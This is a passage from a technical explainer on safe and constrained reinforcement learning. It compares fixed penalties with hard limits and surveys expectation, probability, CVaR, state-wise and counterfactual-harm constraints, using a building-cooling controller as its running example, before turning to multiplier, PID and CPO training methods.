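A well-known theorem seems to contradict these examples. Paternain and others proved in 2019 that the duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning, even though these problems are not convex in the policy. For any weight λ, the highest penalised score that any policy achieves, plus λ times the limit, is an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn, because a feasible policy never loses more than λ times the limit in penalties. The lowest of these bounds over all weights is the dual value, and the duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the best performance within the limit.

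The two-state example agrees with the theorem. Its limit is zero, so the bound at each weight is the highest score in the table for that weight. The bounds are 0.55 at a weight of 0.9, 0.5 at 1 and 0.525 at 1.1. The lowest, 0.5, equals what the best feasible policy earns.

Training in the ordinary way with the optimal weight, here 1, can still produce a policy that violates the constraint, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain. The theorem gives the right value for the best performance, but it does not identify a policy that achieves it. The best feasible policies always have the highest penalised score at the optimal weight, but infeasible policies may have the same score. In both the two-state and the patrol example, all policies have the same score at that weight.

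If only one policy has the highest score at the optimal weight, it must solve the constrained problem, so the method works. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread. Ordinary reinforcement learning always has a deterministic optimal policy, while constrained problems often need a policy that randomizes its actions. When every solution to the constrained problem randomizes, some deterministic policy must tie with those solutions at the optimal weight.

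Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so she can't work out her own best strategy from his. She should still mix her moves equally, because Bob could exploit any other mix if he were free to adjust. Likewise, the right policy is the one that would hold up if the penalty weight could change in response to it, and keeping the weight fixed doesn't test this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weights while the robot is running, so that it switches between policies and meets its requirements on average over time.

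### Trade-off curves with a dent

Penalties can also miss the best feasible policy when no randomness is involved. Suppose the cooling team has three finished controllers.

| | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros saved per day | 300 | 320 | 420 |
| Hours per day above the ceiling | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Penalised score at 200 euros per hour | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Penalised score at 400 euros per hour | 300 | 280 | 300 |
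| Penalised score at 500 euros per hour | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Gate at 0.1 hours | passes | passes | fails |

The gate selects Middle, which saves more than the other policy that passes. No penalty weight would select Middle, because it beats Cautious only at weights below 200 and beats Bold only at weights above 500. On a graph of savings against hours, Middle lies below the straight line from Cautious to Bold, and a weighted sum can't select a policy below that line.

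Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure with school trigonometry. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, where the cosine is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, its minimum is at 90°, where the sine is twice the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which satisfies the limit but gives the largest possible cosine. The multiplier for this problem is 0.58, and using it as the weight also gives 90°. At c = 1, 0° and 90° tie with a total of 1, but the correct answer has a worse total of 1.37, whereas in the two-state example the right policy was among those tied for best.

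Randomly mixing policies can fill in such dents. If the cooling team ran Cautious on two days out of three and Bold on the third, it would save 340 euros and overheat the building for 0.1 hours a day on average. That is better than Middle and still within the limit. When policies can be mixed this way, their trade-off curve has no dents, which is essentially why the duality gap is zero. But with the cooling team's mix, the building would overheat for 18 minutes every third day, and an operator might well prefer Middle.

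Nobody can easily tell in advance whether a problem's trade-off curve has a dent at the limit. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking would require knowing the curve around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

Ramirez and colleagues also experimented with a small classifier that had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The feasible result closest to the target classified 74% of cases correctly. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target and classified 84% correctly. This is evidence that a suitable weight is hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might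 well have found one.

### What the critics of penalties concede

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints and against penalties that apply a fixed weight to the whole constrained quantity. They exempt classical methods that penalise only the excess over the limit, and they accept much of the case for penalties.

They make an exception for soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit may impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. They also grant that a penalty is simple to use, since a team writes one objective, keeps its usual training software and has no extra machinery to maintain. But they respond that adjusting the penalty weight during training needs nearly the same software, and added about 5% to the running time in one of their tests and under 2% in another.

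Admittedly, fixed penalties also often work adequately after moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. They are right, but the distinction matters less if the team trains policies at many weights and then applies the gate. Dents and ties may still cause the team to miss the best feasible policy, as a sweep of weights would miss Middle. The team then loses 20 euros a day, but the building does not overheat. Without the gate, the same gap between the two problems can lead the team to put Bold into service.

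The last two concessions are that constrained training can be hard to get right, because the adjustments may oscillate or never settle, and that a policy that meets its limit in training may break it in use. Penalties have the second problem too. The first is a real drawback of constrained methods, which Ramirez and colleagues admit still need more tuning than they should.

### Do all goals reduce to one reward?

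A more fundamental objection is that a separate limit is never needed. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If this is right, an operator who insists on a separate limit is either describing an ordinary reward in a roundabout way or expressing incoherent preferences.

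Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start from a person's preferences between gambles over possible histories of a system, and prove that a single reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how much later events count compared with earlier ones. Two of the standard four matter here:

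- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

One way to put safety first is strict priority, where any reduction in violations, however small, outweighs any gain in performance. Under strict priority, Cautious ranks first, then the old controller, which saves nothing and never overheats, then Bold. Suppose the operator runs Cautious with a small chance of running Bold instead. Even a one-in-a-million chance of Bold adds some expected overheating, so the gamble ranks below the old controller. With no chance of Bold it ranks above, so no probability makes the two equal, which violates the continuity axiom. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped this axiom in the 1950s and obtained a theory of this kind, with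 a ranked list of utilities instead of a single one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that such a ranking places an infinitesimal gain in the first priority above a large gain in the second. Few operators want that, and a gate does not require it, because below the limit the operator is free to pursue performance.

A limit on expected violation cost breaks both axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example of four outcomes, and the three cooling controllers can show it too. With a limit of 0.1 hours, the operator prefers Middle to Bold. Suppose, however, that the plant runs Cautious with probability two thirds, and the operator chooses only what happens the rest of the time. With Middle, the plant saves 307 euros and overheats for 0.03 hours on average. With Bold it saves 340 euros and overheats for 0.1 hours, which is within the limit. The operator now prefers Bold, and this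 violates independence. Continuity fails because the operator prefers Middle to Cautious and Cautious to Bold, but Middle is already at the limit. Adding any chance of Bold makes the gamble infeasible, and therefore worse than Cautious. (The printed continuity example in Bowling and colleagues' article calls a feasible outcome infeasible, but the argument works with another of their four outcomes in its place.)

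Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result without appealing to rationality. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards only if that rule is a weighted sum. Neither strict priority nor a rule that first meets a threshold and then maximises performance qualifies, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. This standard is demanding because the reward must reproduce the order of all policies, not just the choice of the best one. They point out that any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal under some reward, but a designer would generally have to know the policy already to write that reward down.

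Defenders of the reward hypothesis have a good reply, which is that the limit is at fault. If the operator rolls a die each morning to choose a controller and it comes up Bold, the building will overheat for 18 minutes under a controller that would fail the gate by itself. It seems odd to call this acceptable just because the die could have landed differently. The reply would be very strong if the harm were a single irreversible disaster.

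The case for independence is weaker for harms that accumulate, because independence is most convincing when only one of the possible outcomes can happen. Over a year, the building can run Cautious for two days for every day of Bold. Both kinds of day then happen, and the building actually overheats for an average of 0.1 hours a day.

Even an operator who accepts all five axioms gets little practical help from them. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from a person's preferences, but the person has to supply those preferences, including the exact odds at which a gamble involving Bold becomes as good as Cautious. A team that cannot decide how heavily to penalize an hour of overheating cannot give those odds either. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that expected-cost limits fully describe what an operator wants, but it does not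 support using a guessed penalty weight.

### Does every limit imply a price?

An economist might object that by setting a limit, the team has also put a price on overheating, even if it didn't intend to. With the single-dial controller, a limit of 0.1 hours means giving up savings at a rate of 400 euros per hour of overheating avoided. This rate is the multiplier, the limit's implicit price, and the economist would argue that it is more honest to state it openly and debate it.

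The argument becomes more persuasive when an organisation has several limits. Suppose the company runs a second building of the same kind, whose limit implies a price of 4,000 euros per hour. Allowing the second building an extra 0.01 hours of overheating a day, and the first 0.01 hours less, would save about 36 euros a day with no more overheating in total. This waste is hard to see with separate limits, and a common price would remove it. A published price also avoids the complaint that a team can quietly lower a penalty weight, since everyone can see the price change.

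But the multiplier is a poor measure of how bad overheating is. It measures what the limit costs the operator, so it rises and falls with the price of electricity, as the break-even weight between policies A and C did. A better learning algorithm that finds the same savings without overheating could bring the multiplier close to zero, even though the operator still cares about overheating.

Some binding limits also have no corresponding penalty weight. If the team has only Cautious, Middle and Bold and does not mix them, a limit of 0.1 hours selects Middle, but no penalty weight would lead anyone to choose it. Even when a corresponding weight exists, using it may not reproduce the limit, as the two-state example shows at a weight of 1.

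The main difference is that under a fixed price, overheating increases whenever it becomes more profitable, and nothing caps it. At 400 euros per hour, a doubling of the savings would move the best setting of the dial from 0.1 to 0.3 hours. That is the right response if money can compensate for the harm, as with wear on a compressor or a late delivery for which the customer receives a refund. In those cases an openly stated price is better than a limit, and the charge belongs in the ordinary running costs. But if too much heat endangers patients in a hospital ward, a rise in the price of electricity does not justify allowing more of it.

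An operator can also use both a constraint and a penalty, as Britain's workplace safety regulator does when it sets a ceiling on risk and then weighs costs against benefits below it. The multiplier then gives useful information to whoever sets the limit. If they learn that the last few minutes of protection cost ten times as much in one building as in another, they have good reason to reconsider both limits, and can do so before anyone trains the next policy.

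## Which measure of violation should the limit apply to?

A dangerous policy can also pass a gate whose limit applies to the wrong quantity. Suppose the cooling team has two more policies, Brief and Long, that both average 0.1 hours per day above the temperature ceiling. Brief exceeds the ceiling for six minutes every day. Long stays within it on 99 days out of 100 and exceeds it for ten hours on the other day. Both pass the gate, so the team will install Long if it saves one euro a day more than Brief.

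Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this weakness of averages "expectation myopia".

### Four kinds of limit

Let C be the total violation cost of one run, which here means the hours above the ceiling in one day. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint, but the main choice is between four kinds of limit:

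- Expected cumulative cost, E[C] ≤ d. This is the ordinary gate, which limits the daily average.
- Probability of any violation, P(C > 0) ≤ δ. At most a share δ of days may contain any overheating at all.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. The worst share α of days, such as the worst 1%, may average at most d hours.
- State-wise limit, c_t = 0 at every step t of every run, where c_t is the violation cost at that step. The building may never exceed the ceiling.

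| | Brief | Long | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Days with any violation | 100% | 1% | Long |
| Average of the worst 1% of days | 0.1 hours | 10 hours | Brief |
| Never above the ceiling | fails | fails | Neither |

The right ranking depends on how damage grows with the duration of overheating. If every hour of overheating does the same damage, the policies are equally bad. If any overheating sets off an alarm and empties the building, Long is much better, with one evacuation in 100 days instead of 100. But if equipment tolerates a few minutes of overheating and fails after several hours, Brief is better. For example, if damage grows with the square of the hours, Brief does 1 unit of damage in 100 days and Long does 100. Of the four limits, only CVaR ranks the policies correctly in that case.

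An engineer who knows roughly how damage grows can build that into the violation cost. Chemingui and colleagues express this generally as a limit on E[h(C)], where the function h converts a run's total cost into whatever the operator cares about. For example, h can square the hours, or it can count 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, which gives the probability limit. Their method caps the cost at the limit, so a day with 0.1 hours of overheating counts the same as a day with ten hours. They argue that once a run exceeds its budget, the size of the excess is secondary. That may suit collisions, but it would be a poor choice for this building.

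CVaR requires some care. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, define it as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk, which is the cost that only a share α of runs exceed. This works when costs vary smoothly. For Long with α at 5%, however, the value at risk is zero, so the average includes every day and comes to 0.1 hours. The worst five days in a hundred actually average two hours. A standard formula that handles both cases is

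CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over b of b + E[max(0, C − b)] / α.

A limit on the value at risk itself would be even worse. At 5% it is 0.1 hours for Brief and zero for Long, because it does not count any disaster that happens less than 5% of the time.

A simpler way to control bad days is to limit the average excess, E[max(0, C − d)], which Jiang and colleagues also call CVaR. When d is 0.1 hours, the average excess is zero for Brief and 0.099 hours per day for Long.

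Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that a policy can meet a limit on average violation even when many of its runs exceed that limit. They trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on the average violation per run. One policy averaged 24.4, but 36% of its runs exceeded 25, and those runs averaged 46. When they constrained the excess over 25 instead of the average, 9% of runs exceeded 25 and those averaged 31, while the return fell only about 2%, from 34.0 to 33.3. In a second pair of policies, trained for that one limit rather than for a range of limits, the same change reduced the share of runs over 25 from 33% to under 1%, but the return fell about 18%, from 36.8 to 30.1.

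### Limits on probability

A probability limit is the natural choice when a single violation is the whole disaster. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose chance of hitting an obstacle during a run must stay below a set level. They point out that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee this, but the two limits are not equivalent. The guarantee comes from an inequality that Wachi and colleagues prove:

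P(at least one violating step) ≤ E[number of violating steps].

If the cooling policy acts every six minutes, Brief and Long both average one violating step per day. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 1% of days contain any overheating, the team would have to limit the average to 0.01 steps, or 3.6 seconds, per day. Long's average would be 100 times that limit, even though it overheats the building on only 1% of days. The inequality also requires an undiscounted count of violating steps.

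The team must also state the period that the probability covers. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park et al., 2025) notes that the chance of having had no failure can only fall with time, and that over an unlimited period it is typically zero. If Long's bad days occur independently, it has a 1% chance of overheating the building on any given day but a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If a supplier quotes the daily figure and the customer assumes it is annual, the customer will greatly underestimate the risk.

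### When a limit should hold in every state

For Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, limits on a run's total suit quantities such as energy use, while avoiding accidents and damage requires a limit at every decision. But a violation may be unavoidable by the time it is one step away. They therefore limit the expected future violation cost, Q_c, at every state the policy visits:

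Q_c(s_t, a_t) ≤ δ for every t,

where s_t is the state and a_t the action. Suppose Long's bad days begin when it drains the store of chilled water on a hot morning. Averaged over all mornings, the expected overheating is 0.1 hours. On that particular morning it is ten hours, so Long breaks any state-wise limit below ten, before the building has warmed up at all.

A milder rule applies to each run instead of each state, and requires every day's total to stay within 0.1 hours. Brief satisfies this rule and Long does not. The rule limits violations on even the worst day without forbidding them entirely, which may be close to what this plant's operator wants. However, no finite number of test days can show that a policy will always satisfy it.

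### How severe, and for how long without a break

The number of hours above the ceiling doesn't show how hot the building became. Multiplying hours by degrees above the ceiling helps, but six minutes at 20 degrees above and two hours at one degree above both come to two degree-hours. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the largest violation cost at any point in a run, for applications where controlling the total is not enough. A peak limit does not restrict how long a violation lasts, so an operator who worries about both peak and duration needs a limit on each.

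A daily total is also the same for ten separate hours of heat as for ten hours in a row. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of persistence, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each run, they find the longest unbroken series of violating steps and divide its length by the run's. They then take the largest result in each batch of runs and average over batches. With six-minute steps, a day has 240 steps. Brief's longest series is one step, so its EMCC is 1/240, or 0.004. Long reaches 100/240, or 0.42, on its bad day.

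Long's EMCC depends on the batch size. It is about 0.04 with batches of ten days and 0.26 with batches of a hundred, because larger batches are more likely to include a bad day. This complicates the article's comparisons, because some algorithms collected ten or twenty runs per batch and others only one.

EMCC is meant for monitoring training, and an algorithm that scores better on it can still produce a less safe final policy. In one task, two algorithms each violated the constraint on 11% of steps over the whole of training. In the last third of training, their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50, so the first algorithm explored with much shorter violations. But its final policies averaged a violation cost of 8.28 against a limit of 5, while the other algorithm's averaged 0.01. These averages come from only three training runs, but they are enough to show that developers shouldn't use EMCC to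 choose which policy to release.

For release, the team could limit the longest unbroken period above the ceiling, in hours. Dividing by the length of the run would make a ten-hour failure look smaller in a week-long test than in a one-day test, although the heat is the same. A policy could still get around the limit by cooling the building just below the ceiling for six minutes in every hour, which restarts the count. A limit on total hours above the ceiling prevents this.

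### Several constraints need several limits

Suppose the plant must also control humidity, with its own limit of 0.1 hours per day outside the permitted range. If the team adds the hours of violation together and limits the sum to 0.2, a policy that always keeps humidity within range could overheat the building for 0.2 hours a day, twice the limit for heat. Giving heat a larger weight in the sum would still let a policy offset more of one violation with less of the other. The team would also face the same problems in choosing the weights as it would with a penalised score.

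The same applies to averages over places. If the limit applies to the average of 20 rooms, one room can overheat for two hours every day while the others stay cool.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested separate limits on a driving task whose standard violation cost adds up three components: entering hazard zones, touching vases and moving them. Loosening only the hazard limit raised the hazard cost from 2.7 to 5.9 and left the cost of moving vases about the same, so an operator can see the effect of each limit. Separate limits need not reduce performance. With a limit of 15 on each component, the car earned a return of 14.2 at a total violation cost of 12.5, while their policy with a single summed cost earned a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

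Separate limits can add up to more risk than the operator expects. If a policy is allowed to violate each of five constraints on 1% of days, it could violate at least one of them on as many as 5% of days. An operator who cares about this combined rate should limit it as well.

### When no policy can avoid a violation

Some runs start in a state that already violates the constraint. Suppose an overnight power cut leaves the building too hot on one day in ten, and even the best possible controller needs two hours to cool it. These days alone add 0.2 hours to the average daily violation, so every policy fails a limit of 0.1 hours. The old controller then stays in use, however badly it handles hot mornings.

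A state can also look safe when it is already too late. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle, which has not hit anything yet but will do so whatever the policy does. To identify such states, let h(s) be the amount by which state s breaks the constraint, negative if there is room to spare. The best achievable worst violation from s is

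V*(s) = the minimum over policies of the maximum over time of h(s_t).

If V*(s) is zero or less, some policy can avoid a violation forever. If it is positive, none can.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) applies its state-wise limit only to starting states from which some policy can stay safe. This avoids penalising a policy for violations it could not prevent, but it leaves hot mornings without a limit, so a policy could do nothing about the heat until evening. Other methods give the policy a different task where no policy can stay safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) minimises the size of future violations, while *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to return to safety with the least total violation on the way.

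These methods still require identifying the states from which no policy can avoid a violation. Computing this set exactly is intractable for most realistic systems, and a team that includes too many states will excuse violations that a better policy could have avoided.

### Limiting the harm a policy adds

Another approach is to compare the policy with a default that the operator already considers reasonably safe, such as braking hard. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formally defines harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In an example with drug doses, the standard method of choosing a dose did unnecessary harm, and the paper's method reduced that harm without making the treatment less effective. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) turned the idea into a constraint for reinforcement learning.

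The obvious limit requires the new policy to violate the constraint no more, on average, than the default policy does. Vaskov and colleagues explain why this is unsafe. The cooling plant can illustrate the problem, with the old controller as the default.

| | Share of days | Default | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building starts hot | 10% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Ordinary day | 90% | 0 hours | 0.2 hours |
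| Average | | 0.4 hours | 0.38 hours |

The new policy passes because its improvement on hot mornings offsets the nine days out of ten when it overheats a building that the default would have kept cool. Switching to CVaR doesn't help here, because the worst 10% of days average four hours of overheating under the default and only two under the new policy.

Vaskov and colleagues instead compare the two policies under the same random events, such as the same weather and the same faults. In simplified notation, the harm from state s is

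H(s) = E[max(0, V_π − max(0, V_μ))],

where V_π is the worst violation that follows under the new policy and V_μ is the worst under the default μ. The outer maximum prevents a good day from cancelling a bad one. The inner maximum means that the new policy need not match any extra safety margin the default happens to keep. The constraint requires harm to be zero. If we measure violation in hours per day, as in the table, the new policy adds an average of 0.18 hours of harm per day, so it fails.

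The harm constraint was tested on a simulated truck that had to park its trailer. The default was to brake as hard as possible without changing the steering, which could not avoid a collision from 22% of starts. Policies trained with the average comparison did harm in 23% of runs and parked safely in 79% of runs from starts that the default could handle. Policies trained with the harm constraint did harm in 11% of runs and parked safely in 93% of runs from those same starts. This is a clear improvement, but the constraint requires zero harm. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because harm is measured against the same default that the method used in training.

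*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a policy does harm separately from how much harm it does, which would distinguish Brief from Long. But its training procedure subtracts a harm penalty from the recorded outcomes, so a team would need to check both the frequency and the amount of harm against limits after training.

The main weakness of any such limit is that the default may be poor. A truck that only brakes will hit obstacles it could have steered around, and the harm constraint does not penalize a new policy for hitting them too. Some of the trained policies avoided collisions that the default did not, so some of the default's collisions were avoidable. Vaskov and colleagues report that this did not make their policies less safe in the experiments, where the default was crude but sensible. With a default that crashes often, a policy could do no harm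 by this definition and still be very dangerous.

Compared with the old controller, a policy that takes four hours to cool the building on hot mornings adds no harm, because the old controller also takes four hours. A better controller would need only two. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping the absolute limit of 0.1 hours for ordinary days, using the comparison only for hot mornings, and replacing the default controller whenever a better one passes. If the first default is bad, the first few replacements may be bad too.

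## How does constrained reinforcement learning handle the limit during training?

Constrained reinforcement learning methods take the limit as an input. The engineer enters 0.1 hours, and the algorithm searches for the policy that saves the most money within that limit, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a penalty weight. The methods differ in where the limit enters the calculation and in what they guarantee. Some of the best-known guarantees apply only to an average over all the policies tried during training, so the single policy a team installs may still exceed the limit.

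### Multiplier methods and the cost critic

The most common family replaces the fixed penalty weight with a multiplier, which the algorithm raises while the policy exceeds its limit and lowers while there is slack. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of simulated days, and record the euros saved and the hours above the ceiling separately.
2. Use the records to update two learned estimates. The reward critic predicts the future reward from each state, and the cost critic predicts the future violation cost.
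3. For each recorded action, estimate how much more reward and how much more violation it leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Subtract λ times the extra violation from the extra reward, and make the actions with the best results more likely.
4. Compare the batch's average violation cost with the limit, and update the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The engineer chooses the step size η. Step 3 is ordinary penalised training at the current value of λ, and the limit appears only in step 4.

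A single critic could predict the penalised score directly, as in some earlier methods. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses two critics because the multiplier λ may change quickly. If a single critic has learned its predictions at a multiplier of 500 euros per hour, they are all out of date when the multiplier reaches 900. With two critics, the algorithm only has to combine the same two predictions with a new weight.

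In this scheme, the multiplier λ depends on recorded violations, not on the cost critic's predictions. A poor cost critic can steer the policy towards bad actions, but λ still rises when the building overheats.

Many versions also discount later violations, so overheating late in a run counts less against the limit. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by using the undiscounted total for each run. An engineer who states a limit in hours should check that the algorithm counts undiscounted hours.

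### A multiplier that never settles

Policies A, B and C from the earlier table save 900, 1,300 and 1,700 euros a day, and overheat the building for 0.02, 0.6 and 0.9 hours. Suppose training always finds the one with the highest penalised score at the current λ. It finds C when λ is below about 909 and A when λ is above that. It never finds B, because A scores higher than B whenever λ is above 690, and C scores higher than B whenever λ is below 1,333.

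If η is 100, a batch run with C raises the multiplier by 100 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80, and a batch run with A lowers it by 8.

| Update | Multiplier (euros per hour) | Best-scoring policy | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | +80 |
| 12 | 880 | C | +80 |
| 13 | 960 | A | −8 |
| 19 | 912 | A | −8 |
| 20 | 904 | C | +80 |
| 21 | 984 | A | −8 |
| 30 | 912 | A | −8 |
| 31 | 904 | C | +80 |

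From update 20 onwards, the same cycle repeats, with one batch of C followed by ten of A. The average over a cycle is (0.9 + 10 × 0.02)/11 = 0.1 hours, exactly the limit. The average saving is 973 euros, more than A achieves alone. But if the team stops at an arbitrary moment and keeps the latest policy, it has a one in eleven chance of keeping C.

A smaller step size doesn't stop the algorithm from alternating between policies. With η at 10, the multiplier stays closer to 909, but C still runs in one batch out of eleven. No value of λ gives the best score to a policy with exactly 0.1 hours, so the algorithm can reach the limit only by alternating.

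The average comes out right because the multiplier λ is a running total of past violations. Every update adds at least η times the excess over the limit, so if λ starts at zero, the total excess cannot exceed the latest λ divided by η. In the example, the total is at most 984/100, or 9.84 hours, which averages less than 0.01 hours per day over 1,000 updates.

The multiplier does settle in easier problems. The best setting for the single-dial controller from earlier is (500 − λ)/1,000 hours. If η is 500, the multiplier rises from 0 to 200, 300, 350 and 375 as it approaches 400, and the dial falls from 0.5 hours to 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125 as it approaches 0.1. This is about as smooth as such training gets, yet every policy along the way breaks the limit.

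### Guarantees for the average and for the final policy

Most proofs for multiplier methods share the weakness of the A and C example. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual theorem concerns a mixture policy, which picks at random from all the policies produced during training. After enough updates, the mixture is as close as desired to the best performance and to the limit. Using it requires storing every intermediate policy, and any single one of them may violate the limit badly.

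If the team draws a new policy from the mixture every morning, the cooling plant gets the average of 0.1 hours over time. If the team draws only once, the building has a 9% chance of getting C permanently.

Lu and colleagues are among the researchers who seek guarantees for the last policy instead. Their method adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward, which gives every value of λ a single best policy and makes that policy change smoothly as λ changes. Suppose the cooling team picks a controller at random each morning and the bonus is 20 euros per unit of entropy, a standard measure of randomness. At a multiplier of about 961, the best policy is to run A on 91% of days and C on nearly all the rest, which averages 0.1 hours. The multiplier can stay at that value, and the team can stop training.

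The final policy is then feasible, but it still overheats the building for 54 minutes on about one day in eleven. Ruling that out would require a different measure of violation.

The conditions are also narrow. The main theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and an extension covers a simple class of policies built from fixed features, but neither covers the neural networks that most teams train. Lu and colleagues do remove one awkward assumption of earlier proofs, that a run may start in any state. For their method that updates the policy once per multiplier update, the number of updates needed grows as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. A design that nearly solves for the best policy before each multiplier update reduces this growth to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many.

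*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes a small experiment in which the last policy of a standard multiplier method violated its constraint because training was still oscillating. Two modified methods ended within the constraint, though one earned slightly less reward because of its added randomness.

A team can also avoid the problem without new theory by saving many policies during training and testing each one. In the cooling example, ten of every eleven saved policies are A.

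### Faster multipliers

Real training adds another source of oscillation because the policy changes only a little in each round and so takes time to adapt to a new λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an extreme case from their patrol robot. At about rollout 382,000, the multiplier for one region passed the value at which the robot should have stayed there. The policy didn't switch until about rollout 390,000, so the multiplier kept rising and overshot.

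The policy can also change faster than the multiplier. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its violation cost spiked before the multiplier adjusted. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler robot safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

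Stooke and colleagues noticed that the multiplier update is a form of integral control, which control engineers know is prone to this kind of overshoot. They replaced it with the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller found throughout industry:

λ = max(0, K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest increase in violation cost))

The proportional term responds at once to a violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term raises λ when the violation cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit. The accumulated excess works as before and is still needed because a small violation could otherwise persist forever. On several simulated robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation. Making the ordinary multiplier update faster also reduced oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned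 less reward.

Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier adjusts automatically when the reward changes. If electricity doubles in price, the multiplier reaches the new boundary between A and C, but takes about twice as long with the same step size. Stooke and colleagues therefore also rescale the two training signals relative to each other. With this rescaling, training was almost identical when they multiplied or divided all rewards by 10.

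PID control cannot eliminate the alternation between A and C. As long as the accumulated excess stays bounded, the violations must average out to the limit, so C must still run about 9% of the time. The three gains K_P, K_I and K_D also need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that settings that work on one task rarely work on another. Its alternative method estimates and corrects for the disturbance that policy changes and noise cause. The method also starts training with a target equal to the current violation cost and lowers the target smoothly to the limit. This deliberately tolerates early violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real plant.

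Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary multiplier and add a temporary extra weight whenever the policy exceeds its limit. This weight is smaller where the violation cost is more sensitive to small changes in the policy, because a strong correction there would overshoot. They prove that the addition does not change which policies solve the constrained problem. Their convergence result assumes that some policy satisfies the limit by a margin. It guarantees only an approximate stationary point, meaning a policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

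### Enforcing the limit in every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, applies the limit each time it changes the policy. Before an update, it predicts the new policy's violation cost from data recorded under the current one:

predicted cost = J_c(π_k) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ)

Here π_k is the current policy, γ is the discount factor, and A_c is the cost critic's estimate of the extra future violation that an action causes. CPO then searches for the update that most improves predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below d and the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at or below δ. KL divergence measures how much the policies' action probabilities differ, and CPO limits it because the prediction is reliable only for small changes.

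If the dial starts at 0.05 hours, CPO should move it up to 0.1 and hold it there. A multiplier method starting from λ = 0 would begin at 0.5 and come down. Staying at or below 0.1 throughout training is a considerable advantage for a policy that learns on the real plant.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

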